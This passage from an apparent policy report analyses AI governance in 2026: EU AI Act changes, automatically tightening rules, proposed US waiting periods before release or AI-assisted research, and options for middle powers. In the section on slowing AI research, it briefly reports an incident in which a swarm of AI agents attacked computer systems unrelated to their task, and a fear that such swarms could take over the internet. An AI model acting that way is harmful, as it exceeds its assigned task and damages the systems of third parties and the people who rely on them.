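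The AI Act supports part of this argument. The preamble to the 2026 amendments calls the burden of compliance "heavier than expected", and the amendments extend relief for small businesses to somewhat larger ones. General law also already covers some of the same harms. An employer whose software discriminates against women is breaking equality law, even though the AI Act's rules on hiring will not apply until December 2027.

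Dickinson also distrusts the officials who enforce specialised laws, because they must choose whom to pursue and may do so for political reasons or to protect their careers. A drug regulator, for example, takes the blame if it approves a harmful medicine, but few people notice the patients who suffer because it delayed a good one. An AI regulator with the power to block releases would face much the same incentives.

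But broad, older laws have this problem too. The American order against Fable 5 used export controls that predate frontier models, and it raised the suspicions of political motive that Dickinson describes. Dickinson wants judges to develop the law case by case, so might not defend that order. Dickinson's own case study, the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, is awkward for the same reason. Congress aimed it at hackers who broke into government and financial systems, then in 1996 extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet. Prosecutors used its ambiguous wording against conduct far removed from hacking until courts narrowed it. The law did much of its damage because it was too vague and too broad, and more general wording would not have fixed that.

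General law is weakest when it is very dangerous to wait for a court. A negligence claim normally needs a victim, a defendant and proof that the defendant harmed the victim. If a criminal uses an open-weight model to shut down a hospital, the patients may never find out who did it, and a judgment years later would not give them the care they missed. Courts also don't usually require a company to test a model before release or to warn a foreign government that its agent has broken into a public website. Dickinson accepts that new legislation is sometimes sensible. Testing and reporting requirements are good candidates, because they give officials information that no lawsuit would produce in time.

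### Rules that tighten automatically

Legislators could also assume that they will misjudge the pace of progress, and write a law that adjusts to it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows its method from Basel III, the international banking rules drawn up after the financial crisis of 2007–08. Under those rules, regulators can make banks build up extra capital while lending is booming and let them use it in a downturn. The paper proposes similarly tightening requirements on AI developers when capabilities surge and relaxing them in calmer periods. Its "Capability Surge Index" would track how fast a combined measure for the leading laboratories was changing, along with progress on tests of AI agents and any results that crossed danger levels set in advance.

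Such a rule shortens response time by removing most of the decision step, as the cabinet's advance agreement did in the hospital example. The paper also argues that companies find it harder to time their releases around a moving threshold than a fixed one, and that rules that visibly relax are more likely to survive a change of government. The last point is plausible, given how much of the AI Act the EU postponed within two years.

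Liu proposes triggers for a slower problem, the effect of robots on work. In one example, officials would review a warehouse operator if its robots' working hours rose by more than 20% in a year while human hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. The results could include advance notice to workers and retraining that the company helps pay for. The figures are only illustrative, and Liu warns that companies may manipulate the data. The triggers also cannot work until somebody requires companies to report that data.

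A measure of recent progress is good at detecting a steady acceleration but bad at anticipating a jump. Suppose a regulator tightens its rules whenever an index has risen by more than 10 points in six months. The index has risen by only 6 points, so the relaxed rules apply when a company releases a model that is 8 points better than any other. That brings the rise to 14 points and the rules tighten, but the model is already on sale. Something similar could have happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of the trend. The paper's danger tests would help only if the company ran them before release and had to report the results.

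The comparison with banking is also weaker for relaxing rules than for tightening them. Regulators let banks use their extra capital in a recession to absorb losses, but a pause in AI progress does not make existing models less dangerous. A regulator might reasonably ask for less frequent tests when nothing has changed for a year, but it should not let a company remove the safeguards on a model that can still attack a power grid. It would be safer to let rules tighten automatically and require an official to justify each relaxation.

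Automatic tightening also has a drawback. If one company's breakthrough triggers stricter rules for every developer, those rules burden smaller rivals that did not create the risk, and may even benefit the leader. Basing the strictest duties on each model's own test results would avoid most of this problem, but only if companies cannot fool the testers.

The EU could try a version of this without another amending law. The AI Act already lets the Commission use delegated acts to add new benchmarks to its test for systemic risk. If the Commission set these benchmarks before the next unexpected advance, a model that reached them could face the stricter duties quickly, without the Commission first having to begin a procedure that can take up to six months.

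## American proposals to make deployment wait

The European Union struggled with the AI Act because its response time, R, was long. A government can also try to lengthen the decision window, W, by delaying the technology. During 2026, American officials, AI companies and members of Congress proposed making developers wait before they release a model, before they use it to help build the next one, or before they train it. By early December no law required any of these waits, although Anthropic had started some of its own.

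### Thirty days, if the developer agrees

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to design a framework through which a developer could show the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The framework covers models whose hacking ability passes a threshold that the director of the NSA sets with classified tests. The government and the developer then choose the partners together to help protect critical infrastructure.

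Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) described the 30 days as a period before public release, but under the order they fall before the partners get the model. The public would wait longer if the company gave its partners the model first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

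An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. Trump said he feared such a policy could weaken America's technological edge. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the cut to 30 days a minor win for the industry, which still feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory. Ten days after the signing, the order against Fable 5 gave companies a good reason to volunteer.

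The order also gave officials defensive work to do during the wait, which would otherwise do little good. Within 30 days, the Treasury and the cyber agencies had to set up a clearinghouse with the industry to check newly found software flaws and distribute fixes. Other officials had to find ways to get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

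SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the White House was inviting companies to review the framework by 3 August, about two months after the signing. Planning the 30-day wait therefore took the government 60 days, which is quick for a government but would have been too slow for any model released that summer.

### Slowing AI research itself

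The June order deals with what customers and attackers might do with a new model. Many people in the industry worry more about what its developers will do with it, because a model that is good at AI research can help build a better one. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies warned in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that this could make capabilities grow faster than anyone could understand or control. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not propose a specific waiting period. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

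In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's wise talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. In September he proposed slowing down AI as well, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about that summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

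Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company, with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers used the time to make models safer. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too simple to reveal much about the dangers of later ones.

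On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a significantly more capable model could help improve future frontier models. This rule would not stop customers, including hospitals and hackers, from buying access to the model on its first day. Delaying sales would require another power he proposed, which would let the government block a model's release, or a company's own training and use of it, if the risk was unacceptable. He wants such decisions to follow a well-defined procedure, unlike the June order against Fable 5, so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret.

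### What companies have done voluntarily

Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the race with other companies. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It says the delay helped it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

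During the 14 days, Anthropic's staff can still use the new model for safety and security research. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, which leaves Anthropic free to drop them.

The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Amodei says no safety incident caused the delay in training, which the company will extend if it is not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. According to Parekh, Amodei considers six weeks a long time in a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic sets the standard for its own progress and alone decides when each delay ends.

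Trump has also asked companies to accept outside checks. By the end of September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed a plan based on independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have to hire the auditors by 31 December and face further deadlines in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The plan does not delay any model, though an auditor could check whether a company waits as long as it has promised.

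### Three proposals in Congress

Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI by early December, and none was close to becoming law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in force.

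Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of these proposals, on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing a longer discussion draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, called that fast for Congress. According to the think tank FAI, the July version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Trahan's revised bill drops this provision and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

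Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grew and require meaningful human oversight of its research. In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research. Almost as soon as the act passed, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

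| Measure | What has to wait | How long | Who decides | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Release of a strong hacking model to partners | Up to 30 days | The NSA decides which models qualify; the developer decides whether to take part | No |
| July letter | Nothing yet | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| Amodei's proposed law | Use of a much better model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days, or longer | A qualified agency | If Congress enacts it |
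| Anthropic's waiting period | The same | 14 days | Anthropic | No |
| Anthropic's pause on general releases | Release of new frontier models to the public | Until its filters against misuse improve | Anthropic | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A model the government blocks | No fixed period | Commerce regulator | If enacted, but without binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Release of any advanced model | Until approval | Commerce regulator | If enacted |
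| SAFE AI Act | Release or internal use | Until the model meets government standards | Commerce Secretary | If enacted, mostly after 18 months |

Eleven AI bills passed committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That week three senators had AI proposals ranging from a "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence, but none was scheduled for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

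### What 30, 60 or 90 days would add

In the hospital example, the company starts selling its model on day 60, and an open-weight equivalent appears on day 180. Suppose the government makes the company wait longer to start selling. If the open-weight developer relies on distillation, it cannot start until sales begin, so each extra day of waiting delays the open-weight model by a day. If the developer is making the same discovery independently, the wait does not slow it.

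| Extra wait before sale | Open-weight model, if its developer copies | Unprepared government, which needs 210 days | The same government, if the developer works independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 180 | 30 days late | 30 days late |
| 30 days | Day 210 | Just in time | 30 days late |
| 60 days | Day 240 | 30 days to spare | 30 days late |
| 90 days | Day 270 | 60 days to spare | 30 days late |

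Real followers probably do some of both, so the benefit should be between the last two columns. Early notice helps in either case. If the company had to inform the government at once, and detection took 5 days instead of 30, the government would be only 5 days late even against an independent rival.

Governments and experts have taken several useful steps within 30 days. Britain wrote to business leaders eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Canada's regulator warned banks after 22 days, and the cryptographers' panel needed 14 days to assess Anthropic's lattice attack. Repairs take longer. In May, Amodei thought companies had six to 12 months to repair their software, and even a 90-day wait would cover no more than half of that time.

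A waiting period also achieves little if the testers are too busy to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a pre-release testing requirement is binding only to the extent that CAISI, the government's testing centre, has the staff and tools to test every frontier model. If five developers each released a model every two months, the centre would have 30 to test each year. If it could properly test only 20, it would have to let ten through untested or let the queue grow, whether the waiting period was 30 days or 90.

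Lawmaking takes far longer than any of the proposed waits would allow. The table assumes that a legislature needs a year to get a law into force, that it starts on the first day of the wait, and that the wait delays the open-weight model by the wait's full length. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading models in hacking by four to seven months, or about 122 to 213 days.

| Wait before release | Days until an open-weight equivalent | How late a one-year law would be |
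|---|---|---|
| None | 122 to 213 | 152 to 243 days |
| 30 days | 152 to 243 | 122 to 213 days |
| 60 days | 182 to 273 | 92 to 183 days |
| 90 days | 212 to 303 | 62 to 153 days |

Deployment would have to wait five to eight months for the law to be in place in time. A new law would also probably take more than a year, as the AI Act did. If the SAFE AI Act had become law on 4 December 2026, most of its measures would have taken effect in June 2028. By AISI's estimate, open-weight models would have matched the best closed models of December 2026 at hacking 11 to 14 months before those measures began.

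Legislation is worth pursuing even if it comes too late for one model, because it can still cover every later one. But the risk of delay suggests that Congress should bring the emergency powers and testing requirements into force first, as the SAFE AI Act does with its halting orders, and leave the slower standards for later.

### How much a research wait would slow progress

Amodei's waiting period would apply again with every significantly better model, so its effects would add up. Researchers could still use the old model while they waited. If the new model makes their work *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days sets them back by

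$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days for each generation of models, as long as the wait ends before the next model is ready. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 60-day wait costs 30 days and a 14-day wait costs seven. If it makes research only 20% faster, the 60-day wait costs ten. So the rule has the most effect when AI is accelerating research the most, which is when its supporters most want it.

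Doubling is probably too high an estimate of how much a single generation of models speeds up AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times, and the gain from one model to the next is presumably smaller.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a more detailed model to estimate the total effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland assumes that a 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. This would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four,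 if the company kept the rule throughout. The six-week delay in training would gain only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. These estimates are middle values from very wide ranges, but even the largest of these middle values is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

### Whose interests a wait would serve

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. A leading company can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a newcomer can, and it might welcome a law that slowed its competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to the September essay for a different reason. Karpf wants regulation but does not trust companies to regulate themselves, and noted that Anthropic was winning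 the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it.

Some details of Amodei's plan count against part of this charge. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most newcomers would be exempt. Amodei also asks for two things that a company seeking a shield would be unlikely to ask for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

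Whether the waiting period favours the leading developer depends on how Congress defines a "significantly more capable" model. If it means more capable than any existing model, the leading developer waits while its rivals catch up. Comparing each model with its developer's own last one would make every developer wait and keep the leader ahead. Sacks's charge would be much stronger against this second definition. The best protection against capture is for the government to choose the definition and the testers, and to publish its reasons when it blocks or approves a model.

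Foreign competition is a stronger objection to long waits than to short ones. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. If American companies released three generations of models a year and lost 30 days on each, they would lose 90 days a year and use up a six-month lead in two years. That assumes Chinese developers would keep up their own pace, although copying American models through distillation would be slower if there were fewer new ones to copy. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter export controls, and Mowshowitz agrees that it is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

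Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because that is far longer than any American lead, he thinks it would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A few waits of 60 to 90 days fit within the American lead, so Congress could try one without resolving this disagreement. The year or two that Amodei wants would probably require China's cooperation.

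The research wait also has a loophole. If a company sells its new model while its own researchers are waiting, a foreign developer could buy access and use it for AI research at once. Anthropic's pause on general releases avoids this for now, but a law would have to restrict sales as well.

Waiting also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei takes this seriously, as his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A 90-day wait would matter to some patients. The loss is smaller when customers can keep using the previous model. A wait does the most damage when it keeps a better model from people repairing software, so the June order was right to provide for early access by trusted partners.

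Those partners may all be American. The order permits foreign partners but does not require them, and in June the Commerce Department approved only American organisations for Mythos 5. During a wait, American officials would know what a model could do, while allied governments might not know that it existed. The allies would still benefit from repairs to widely used software, but they could not start repairing their own systems until the wait ended. The United States could spare them most of this delay, without giving them the model, by sending its test results to allied cyber agencies on the day it warns its own banks.

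## The choices open to smaller states

A state that does not develop frontier models cannot make Washington share its test results, and since the order of June 2026 it cannot assume that it will keep its access to the models. It can still choose which suppliers to depend on, what to offer them in return, and which services must keep running if a supplier cuts it off. Governments often call such plans "sovereign AI", although hardly any country could make everything it needs at home, from chips to finished applications.

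Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies: aligning with one superpower, hedging between suppliers, specialising in something others need, and sharing the work with other countries. Many governments are also paying for national models, though some of their advisers would prefer them to adopt foreign ones quickly.

### Aligning with a superpower

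The United Arab Emirates has aligned itself with the United States. It was the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and is spending $20 billion on it. Benaich (2025) objects in *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding* that the project relies entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure. Chatham House thinks the Emirates got a good bargain, because they used their money, energy and location to secure access to advanced models. These views are compatible, since the Emirates could have negotiated well and still become dependent on the United States.

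A government can sign such a deal within months, but building the data centre takes longer, and the Abu Dhabi site was still under construction in November 2025. The arrangement also fails if the superpower later restricts access. The June order restricted users by nationality, so a data centre on Emirati soil would not have kept Fable 5 available to Emirati citizens. Chatham House advises countries that align with a superpower to get written guarantees of access, along with the conditions for suspending them, and to keep enough technical staff to be able to leave the arrangement if the terms get worse.

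Smaller states can align more loosely with the United States by joining Pax Silica, which the US launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chips to models. It had 24 signatories by September 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Membership did not preserve access to Fable 5 in June 2026, when citizens of Japan and South Korea lost it like everyone else, even though both countries had already signed. The EU still joined later that month, although France had at first opposed joining.

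Joining Pax Silica requires little, but what members get is unclear. On 15 November ten governments, including the Emirates, India and Singapore, signed a further declaration in San Francisco that proposed five working groups. The State Department had said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this, if any, the government had spent.

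Members may also have to give up other partnerships. In August Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, on a draft State Department letter to 35 governments. The letter says countries cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The apparent target is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July with 29 founding members. But the draft does not name China, and Brookings points out that its wording could also cover a group of American allies developing AI together. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when Washington would send it. It is evidence of what some American officials want, but giving up other partnerships is not yet a condition of membership.

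### Hedging and mediating

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that it joined Pax Silica in late June. It also signed the agreement that set up WAICO. Joining both follows its long-standing policy of working with competing powers without committing to any of them.

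Kazakhstan can take the risk partly because the United States needs its uranium. It mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of what American civilian reactors received, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Whether the two memberships conflict depends on what Kazakhstan has promised China, which is still unclear. If Washington forces a choice, Kazakhstan could lose investment from whichever side it leaves.

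Richer countries can try to make themselves useful to both the United States and China. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) calls them "technological swing states" and argues that they benefit from how hard AI models are to understand. The two powers cannot easily verify each other's claims about their models, so certificates and audits from a country that both trust become valuable. Tran describes three countries that each take a different approach.

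- Singapore cooperates with each power on particular tasks. It published a framework for governing AI in 2019 and has updated it since, and much of the region's data passes through its cables and data centres. Its strengths are in software and standards, so it can change partners more cheaply than a country with chip factories can.
- India tries to change what the negotiations are about. As host of the G20 summit in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI away from security and towards development, and later international talks adopted some of that language.
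- South Korea delays. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, but it depends on the United States for defence. When Washington restricted chipmaking equipment, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their factories in China.

The Korean waivers are the best evidence that hedging works, because they let two companies do something the rules would otherwise have prevented. But the gains are fragile, since by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke the waivers. The evidence for Singapore and India is mostly about influence over standards and wording, which may be real but does not entitle either country to use a frontier model. Tran does not claim to have shown that their position in the network directly causes their influence.

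Hedging takes less money than building but more skill. Officials have to write contracts that let them change suppliers, and engineers have to make American cloud services work with Chinese hardware and local models. Each supplier's government may also become suspicious. Indonesia has found a fairly cheap way to hedge. Its Sahabat-AI model was built with help from Google Cloud and Nvidia as well as from China's Alibaba and Tsinghua University, according to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*.

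### Supplying something others need

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea makes more than 60% of the world's memory chips. Both positions are very profitable. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect suppliers of scarce hardware, including the Korean memory makers, to receive much of the money from AI, while competition holds down the profits of companies that train models.

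A strong position in the supply chain is hard to turn into political influence. guywj argues in *The Future's Not Set* that ASML gave the Netherlands almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls and instead attracted American pressure. The United States could retaliate in trade, finance or defence, where the Dutch could not match it. The Netherlands had as strong a supply chain position as any middle power could hope for, so a country with a weaker one should not expect to win such a dispute alone.

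Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, suggests in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* that countries such as Germany and Japan automate their industries further and trade that capacity to a superpower for protection and access to AI models. If AI multiplies what a factory can produce, a superpower gains by having more factories on its side. He thinks these countries should negotiate early, because their terms will worsen as AI becomes more important.

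A country can improve an industry it already has within a few years, but building a company like ASML could take decades. Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC, for example, has operated since 1987. Chatham House acknowledges that nobody knows which companies will hold similar positions in the 2030s. A country can also lose a promising company before it understands the company's value, as Britain did in 2014 when Google bought DeepMind for more than $500 million.

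As a remedy, guywj proposes that countries bargain together. Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment and Canadian energy would be harder to dismiss together than separately. The attempt would cost little and would show whether the coalition could hold together before it spent serious money. Brookings advises against using these positions as threats, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. Stopping sales would also hurt the sellers, so threatening to do so would be most useful for deterring a cut-off and least useful for demanding new favours.

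### Building national models

South Korea has had the most success with a national programme. Its government supports several groups of companies that compete to develop models, and it plans a growth fund of 100 trillion won, or tens of billions of dollars. By its science ministry's count, the country produced eight notable models in 2025, more than half of the 13 that the United Nations panel attributed to all countries outside the United States and China. Four more appeared in the first half of 2026. South Korea's models are still not as good as the best American and Chinese ones.

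Japan's Noetra project has the narrower aim of developing models for robots and other machines, using knowledge from Japanese factories. Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in it. Noetra plans two models. The first, due around fiscal year 2028, will handle many kinds of data, and the second, due around fiscal year 2030, will be built for robots. The project faces strong competition from China, which accounted for 54% of new industrial robots in 2024 and has about 4.5 times as many in operation as Japan.

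Noetra also plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which leaves it exposed to American export controls. Japan would own the models and the factory data but would need American permission to replace or expand the computers. The project could stall if Washington blocked the supply of chips before the cluster was complete. Once the chips were installed, Washington would find it much harder to stop the project, so a national model offers more protection than an account with a foreign company.

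India has tried to build a national model for much less. Its $1.1 billion AI programme supports Sarvam AI, whose model is designed for Indian languages. Government platforms still run on Amazon's cloud, according to Sacra. Such a model can be worth having for a country whose languages foreign developers neglect, even if it doesn't make the country more independent.

### Pooling money and computers

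In February 2025 the European Union announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. The European Commission opened the tender for the gigafactories on 30 July 2026, more than 17 months later. It offered up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven sites and hoped to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The first sites are expected to start running around mid-2028, about 40 months after the plan was announced.

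Even the full €30 billion is small next to the more than $700 billion that five American companies were expected to invest in 2026 alone. Brookings blames the delays on member states that compete over who hosts the computers, who pays and whose company leads. It contrasts two earlier European projects. Airbus succeeded because it was a company with its own capital, responsibility for a product and binding orders from customers. Gaia-X, a plan for a European cloud, had a standards association and little money, and nobody was responsible for delivering anything.

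Canada is looking for partners abroad. *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) describes an April deal between the Canadian developer Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha as part of a wider search for alternatives to American and Chinese technology. Companies can agree on a deal much faster than governments can agree on a treaty, but two developers well behind the frontier do not reach it by joining forces.

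In *The Moonshot*, an essay written just after the June order, Leicht (2026) estimates what it would take to reach the frontier. He imagines a project led by the EU, Canada and Australia, which Britain, Japan and South Korea could join.

| Item | Leicht's estimate for four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to reduce political opposition, such as help with energy bills | $80 billion |
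| Staff, including researchers hired from American companies | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting or taking over computers until the new ones are ready | $25 billion |
| Energy and the electricity grid | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents that write code | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

Leicht warns that his chip and data-centre figures could be far off, though probably not by a factor of ten. If all went well, the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch. Noetra's planned cluster has less than 1% as many chips. (Its chips are newer, so the difference in computing power is somewhat smaller.)

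The United States could still block the project by refusing to sell it chips or coding agents. Leicht suggests that the coalition threaten to withhold ASML's machines in return, which he admits is very risky. He told Reed (2026) that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the price. If the coalition took as long to get started as the EU took to open its gigafactory tender, the price would rise by almost $300 billion. Leicht does not expect any of this to happen, because no finance ministry would pay so much for such a speculative project.

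### Adopting foreign models quickly

In *The Race Worth Winning* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), Leicht and Dean Ball argue that middle powers should compete in adapting their governments and economies to use frontier models. They argue that even countries unable to build these models can compete in this, and even lead.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo agree that using AI well matters more than owning it. They give the example of a tax authority that wants to detect fraud. Existing models can search the files for anomalies, but officials must still justify each decision legally and handle appeals, and a better model does not do that for them. An authority that reorganises this work may gain more than one that buys every new model.

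Such reorganisation can also go badly. The United States spent $27 billion digitising hospital records under a 2009 law. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about half their day on those records and only about a quarter with patients. A government should therefore expect to pay for training and new procedures as well as software.

Quick adoption also makes a country more dependent on foreign suppliers. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, describes three dangers. If a supplier raises its prices, a customer needs to be able to switch to another. If computing power runs short and suppliers serve their home market first, contracts with data centres in several countries help. A complete cut-off is the hardest to prepare for, and Leicht recommends secure domestic computers for national security work and an allied model to fall back on. He also recommends that governments negotiate national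 agreements, offering sites and energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access to models, because an ordinary subscription guarantees very little.

American companies have good reasons to keep foreign customers. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months on sale, and that America's data-centre boom assumes a global market. Companies are therefore unlikely to choose to cut off foreign customers for long. But the June order came from the government, which went ahead despite the cost to Anthropic.

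### Waste or insurance?

Leicht argues that a national model some months behind the frontier is a poor investment whatever Washington does. If the United States withholds its best models and they become essential to security, a second-best model will not be good enough. If it keeps selling them, the country could have bought something better. He also worries that a minister who has spent several hundred million on a national developer will be reluctant to admit failure, and may force public bodies to use its products. As an example, he says French civil servants waste the first five minutes of meetings on an official video-call service before giving up and using the phone.

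Garicano and Saa-Requejo want middle powers to pay for such a model, as long as they share it and publish its weights. It would protect them if a superpower restricted access and prevent any one supplier from setting prices at will. They think a coalition could afford it because the model would stay one or two steps behind the frontier. A reader objected that if competition is already making models cheap, there is little reason to spend public money on another competitor. This is a fair criticism of the argument about prices, but it does not address restricted access.

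Leicht's two scenarios leave out a short interruption like the one in June, when a weaker model would have been enough for routine services, though not for cyber-defence. He partly accepts this, suggesting that European allies could keep a developer such as Mistral going as a joint fallback. Countries need only one or two such models between them, so paying for a separate one for each would mostly be a waste.

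### Open-weight models as a fallback

A government may not need to build its own fallback, because it can download an open-weight model for free and adapt it to local languages. It still needs computers and skilled staff to run the model. Brookings concludes that Chinese open-weight models weaken the commercial case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model.

This fallback works only if someone keeps publishing open-weight models. Leicht asks what would happen if Chinese companies stopped after other countries had come to rely on their models. Existing copies would keep working but would fall further behind closed models. If closed models kept improving, a year without a new open-weight model would widen AISI's estimated gap in hacking to 16 to 19 months. A lag that long would be tolerable for translating documents but dangerous for defending a power grid. Investing in a shared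 allied model makes more sense as protection against this risk than against a short interruption in American supply.

Relying on a Chinese model also carries a political risk. In April 2026 the State Department told its diplomats in a cable to raise concerns with foreign governments about Chinese models distilled from American ones, as reported in Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). The cable did not threaten anyone who used these models, but a close American ally might prefer a fallback from another country. Officials should also test any downloaded model for unsafe behaviour, since its publisher has no duty to fix it for them.

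*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes much further and argues that middle powers should be willing to side with China if the United States refuses them the AI they need for their security. Siding with China would create a bigger problem than it solved for a country that relies on American troops. It would also mean depending on Beijing's goodwill, whereas a downloaded model keeps working whatever Beijing decides.

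### Combining the strategies

Brookings makes the main case for combining these options, which it calls "modular sovereignty". Countries would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing, but each would control how it used the results. They would still buy American technology, and use Chinese open-weight models where that was safe. The aim is that no country would be left without a choice if it lost one supplier.

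The paper proposes starting with machines and industry, where American companies are less dominant. China is already strong there and would win on price, so Brookings recommends concentrating on hospitals, electricity grids, railways and other systems where it matters who controls the equipment. Europe, Japan and South Korea could begin with a joint project based on Noetra.

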